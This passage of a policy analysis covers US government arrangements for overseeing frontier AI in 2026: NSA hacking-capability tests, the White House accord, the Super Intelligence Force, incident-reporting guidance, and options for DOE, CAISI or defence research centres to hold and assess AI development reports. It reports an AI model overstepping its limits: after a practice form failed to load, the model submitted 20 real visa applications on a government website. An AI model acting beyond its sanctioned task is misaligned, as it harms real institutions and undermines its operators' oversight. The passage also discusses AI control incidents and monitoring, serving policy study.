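Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the National Security Agency (NSA) the leading technical role on AI models that are good at breaking into computers. The NSA is the Defense Department agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects secret US networks. It had 60 days to create classified tests of hacking ability with the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not name the Secretary of Energy, but it tells the three departments to coordinate with "other agencies, as appropriate", so they could bring in DOE without a new order.

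Taking part is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. But the order includes no request for information about how the developer has already used the model in its own research.

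Under the order, access should come with appropriate requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These cover most of what would worry a company, but the order leaves the terms to a later framework. It also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. A developer seeking compensation for a leak would need a separate contract or have to rely on existing law.

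The White House finished the framework by its August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Participating companies presumably know the terms, but outsiders can't tell how long the government may keep its test results or who may read them.

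The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the voluntary system would have gaps if a major developer stayed out or if 30 days were too short to find the risks. It also pointed out that a collection of sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers, an objection critics also make to a collection at DOE. Participating companies may face probing questions about their models' architecture and training data. The unpublished training method in item (b) of the invented report could therefore come up during an NSA test, even though the company never filed a report about it.

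DOE has a clearer assignment in NSPM-11, the national security memorandum that Trump signed three days after the order. It directs the Secretary of Energy, the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support. DOE could use that authority to help a company protect item (b) from theft without receiving a copy.

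### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised to set up internal monitoring controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to make sure the company fixes any problems (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Forms ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate Federal Efforts*). The administration has officially called AI "super intelligence" since that day.

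An auditor examining a company's controls on AI agents would have good reason to ask about item (a), the 60 percent of research tasks that no human reviewed. But the auditor would work for the company, and the terms Edwards describes do not require anyone to send the findings to the government. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that officials met the six companies again in December. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies are due to have auditors by 31 December, with further dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

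The officials at that meeting came from the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to coordinate federal work on AI. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists its four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law
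- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce

The four officials who lead the Super Intelligence Force report to the President and his chief of staff, and none of them comes from DOE. The Force also has no authority from Congress (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it cannot legally compel a company to hand over information. It may not always need to, because the administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, and that might make companies hesitate to refuse a request.

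The Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. The Force asked the President's science advisers to report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). DOE's laboratories could contribute to all three subjects. However, the Force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

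### The incident reporting system

In *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan (2026) writes that Michael's job is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The work followed an embarrassing disclosure by Anthropic. One of its models was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there between May and August. The Super Intelligence Force responded that it would not tolerate "delayed notification".

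On 16 October the NSA, CISA (Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency) and CAISI (now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) published voluntary guidance, NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). DOE was not an author. The guidance defines a control incident as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable risk of such an incident. The guidance recommends that companies preserve evidence of what happened and notify the government.

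Michael told the Force on 12 November that he was making progress on national standards for reporting, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). That account does not describe a finished system, and the administration does not appear to have announced a role for DOE in it.

Even a finished system might miss everything in the invented report. Item (a) describes a routine practice, which is not an incident even if it is risky. Item (b) is a research success. In item (c), the model gave help relevant to nuclear weapons because its testers asked for it, so this was not a control incident. The government could learn about every accident at a company and still not know that AI agents were doing most of its research.

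DOE might have a role in collecting reports from organizations that are attacked using AI. The Force also discussed how banks, energy firms and emergency services could report such attacks without fear of legal consequences. Electric utilities must already report serious disturbances and cyberattacks to DOE, so the department should hear about an AI agent's attack on a power company anyway. The law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats expires in December 2026 unless Congress renews it. If it lapses, companies' lawyers will probably advise them to share less.

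AI companies have similar fears about their own reports. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid report may show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which would all help a prosecutor or someone suing the company. Ferguson's commission can itself take companies to court. A company might be more open with an agency that has no power to punish it, such as CAISI or DOE, if the law also limited what that agency could pass on.

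### The TRAINS task force

The government tried a more civilian form of cooperation in November 2024. CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, set up and chaired a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. Its other members included DOE and ten of DOE's laboratories, the Defense Department, the NSA, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health.

Each member was to lend its own experts and equipment. Together they would develop new tests, assess risks and red-team models in areas such as nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking and military capabilities. They could do this without agreeing on one agency to be responsible for the whole subject. For a nuclear test, the institute could provide a company's model and DOE the experts who could recognize a dangerous answer.

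The TRAINS task force does not appear to have published any results, so it is hard to say how well it worked. Biden left office two months after it began. The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025 and told it to keep developing and running evaluations with DOE and other agencies. TRAINS may still meet, but Executive Order 14409 does not mention it and puts the NSA in charge of the most urgent tests.

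TRAINS was also designed to test models, not to hold companies' reports. It had no power to demand information, and membership did not oblige any agency to do work for another. A lasting arrangement for AI development reports would have to settle whether it includes that power and what work agencies must do for one another.

### Three ways to divide the work

Congress could have companies send all their reports to DOE. It could instead have them report to a civilian body such as CAISI, which would forward only nuclear or classified material to DOE. Or it could let another agency make the decisions and have DOE store the reports and run tests for that agency. For a company, these options differ mainly in who would read each part of its report.

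| Item in the invented report | DOE receives everything | CAISI receives everything first | DOE stores and tests for another agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Share of research tasks that no human reviewed | DOE analysts, with outside help | CAISI analysts | The deciding agency's analysts |
| (b) Unpublished training method | DOE analysts and a few laboratory researchers | CAISI analysts | The deciding agency's analysts; DOE testers only if asked |
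| (c) Answers about nuclear weapons | Weapons laboratories | Weapons laboratories, once someone has separated the answers | Weapons laboratories, which send their conclusions to the agency |

### If DOE received everything

Sending everything to DOE alone would be simple for companies and would make item (c) easier to handle. A weapons designer who found a worrying answer could ask, through a DOE colleague, whether the training method in item (b) might explain it. The nuclear answers would not have to leave the department, and DOE would not have to explain to another agency why they were dangerous.

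The delays would come with items (a) and (b), because DOE would have to hire or borrow experts to handle them. If item (a) contained signs that the agents had become much better at hacking, DOE would need to tell the NSA. The NSA's threshold for a covered model is classified, so only a DOE analyst with the right clearance could know whether the model had crossed it. The NSA might then ask the company for access to the model, and the company would be answering two agencies about the same subject.

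Item (b) would be most likely to leak through conversation, because the researchers best able to read it also build models for DOE.

This arrangement would need a lot of new law. S. 2938 includes a power to demand information, but Congress would have to add regular reporting, confidentiality, penalties that cover contractors, and funding. It might also have to loosen the limits on the NNSA's AI funds. DOE could start sooner with voluntary agreements like the NNSA's with Anthropic, but companies would probably leave out item (b) if they could choose what to send.

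### If a civilian body received the reports

CAISI already has ties to the companies. The Congressional Research Service describes earlier agreements that gave CAISI's parent agency, NIST, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release. CAISI does not build frontier models or nuclear weapons, so a company would have less reason to fear that officials would use item (b) themselves. The Trade Secrets Act would also cover CAISI's federal staff.

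The risk is in sorting the reports. If a company sent everything to an unclassified system at CAISI, a reader might be partway through item (c) before suspecting that an answer was Restricted Data. CAISI would then have to trace every computer and backup that held the file and wait for DOE to determine whether it was. It would be better for companies to send all answers to nuclear questions directly to DOE and tell CAISI only that they had done so. That would put a lot of harmless material on a classified system, but DOE could release it after review.

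Splitting the report also removes context. DOE might find an answer in item (c) surprisingly good without knowing that item (b) had made the model much better at working through physics problems. CAISI would have the explanation but might not know that DOE needed it. One or two CAISI staff with Q clearances could connect the two parts, and DOE could send back a short unclassified warning about what to look for in the company's next report.

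CAISI's resources are a larger problem. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If the six companies in the White House accord each filed every 90 days, CAISI would receive about 24 reports a year. If each specialist cost $400,000 in pay, equipment and office costs, the entire budget would pay for 25 people, with nothing left for computing or the tests CAISI already runs.

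CAISI can do more with its budget by working with companies. In October, it and Scale AI, a firm that supplies training data and tests, released a set of 600 chemistry questions. The answers to some of them could help with either a useful material or a harmful one. The government chose the subject, and Scale developed the questions and tried them on about 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models often answered even when they recognized that a question could be dangerous. This is an efficient way to make a test, but CAISI could not ask Scale to help read AI development reports, because Meta owns nearly half of Scale and would be filing its own reports.

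CAISI's independence is also in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report in which two former officials said CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its assessments. Critics feared officials might soften its findings to please the industry, while others thought closer ties to the President could bring it more money and influence.

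Placing the reports with a civilian agency outside DOE would therefore not by itself protect them from political pressure. Congress would have to give CAISI a permanent legal basis, a leader who could not be removed without cause, and the right to send its findings to Congress. Congress would also have to require the reports and make them confidential, as it would if DOE held them. Item (c) would need less new law, because DOE's rules on Restricted Data already apply to other agencies.

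### If DOE worked for another agency

Congress could let CAISI or a new office receive the reports and decide how to respond, while DOE kept the files safe and tested models on request. This division would use the department's secure buildings and computers without giving it authority over the companies.

DOE could even store reports that it could not read. A company would encrypt its report so that only the deciding agency had the key, and DOE would hold the encrypted file and its backups. Neither a thief who broke into DOE nor a laboratory scientist looking for ideas would get anything useful. But the deciding agency has to decrypt item (b) to read it, and a copy on one of its office computers would be as easy to steal as if DOE had never been involved. To get the full benefit, the agency's analysts would have to travel to a DOE reading room or have their own secure room. With only a few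 dozen reports a year, the agency might find it simpler to buy its own secure computers.

DOE's testing would be harder to replace. For item (c), the weapons laboratories could tell the agency how much a model would help someone build a weapon and keep the technical reasons secret. For item (b), the agency could ask a laboratory to train small models with and without the method. The testers would have to read the method, and the conflict with DOE's own AI work would return, though for fewer people.

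Work between agencies also takes time. OpenAI took about four months to deliver its model to Los Alamos after agreeing to, far longer than the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows. Suppose the computers and contracts are already in place, and that installing a model takes seven days and writing up secret results takes another seven. That leaves 16 days for testing. If DOE then takes five days to approve the deciding agency's request and another five to release the results, the testers have only six days.

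Sharing the task could also make it unclear who is responsible. If a model later caused harm, DOE could say that it had only answered the questions it was asked, and the other agency could say that it had relied on DOE's experts. The agency should therefore get the full results, not just a summary, and at least one of its staff should have the clearance needed to challenge them.

Some sharing needs no new law, because the Economy Act already lets one federal agency pay another for services, and the 2026 defence act leaves room for the weapons laboratories to do such work. But DOE could refuse a request or give its own work priority. Congress dealt with the same problem when it split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The Energy Reorganization Act requires other agencies to provide, for payment, the research services that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission needs and requests. A similar duty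 would require DOE to provide its laboratories' services to an AI office. The office would still need its own legal power to demand reports, because DOE could test only what someone had already obtained.

### Independent research centres as assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) proposes something close to this third arrangement for the tests under Executive Order 14409. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the models. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

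Four organizations have been named as possible assessors: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four work mainly for the Defense Department and already have secure buildings and technical staff. The Federation of American Scientists argues that they are independent because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They do not depend on money from AI developers and have no stake in whether a particular model counts as covered.

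Sixteen of DOE's 17 laboratories would formally qualify. They have the same legal form and similar conflict-of-interest rules. They also have the secure buildings and, for nuclear questions, better experts than any of the four.

The DOE laboratories would have trouble with the point about developers' money. DOE's Genesis Mission depends on help from AI companies, and the weapons laboratories use OpenAI's model in their work. A laboratory that found a partner's new model to be dangerous might delay its own access to that model, which is the kind of stake the proposal is meant to avoid. The four defence centres also have some ties to the industry. MITRE, for example, has worked with Microsoft on a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. But none of the four belongs to a department that relies on AI companies for its most prominent science programme.

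DOE's laboratories would be more independent of the NSA. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre, and the other three depend on the Department of Defense, which the NSA is part of. An assessor may hesitate to tell its main customer that the customer's test is badly designed. A scientist at Oak Ridge, whose funding comes largely from DOE, would have less to lose by criticising an NSA test.

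According to the proposal, another assessor would add time and cost, but this would be manageable because the centres already have contracts. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use. Outside assessors test a product, and federal officials decide whether to accept it. FedRAMP approvals have often taken many months. Cloud companies also normally pay their own assessors, a weakness the federation's version would avoid.

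For items (a) and (b), a defence centre would have fewer ties to the companies than a DOE laboratory, but it would need to hire people who understand AI research. The government has less choice for item (c), because nearly everyone who can tell whether a weapon design would work is at Los Alamos or Livermore. The laboratories could assign the assessment to weapons designers who have no part in Genesis, pay for it from DOE's own budget, and let a cleared specialist from one of the defence centres check how the designers questioned the model.
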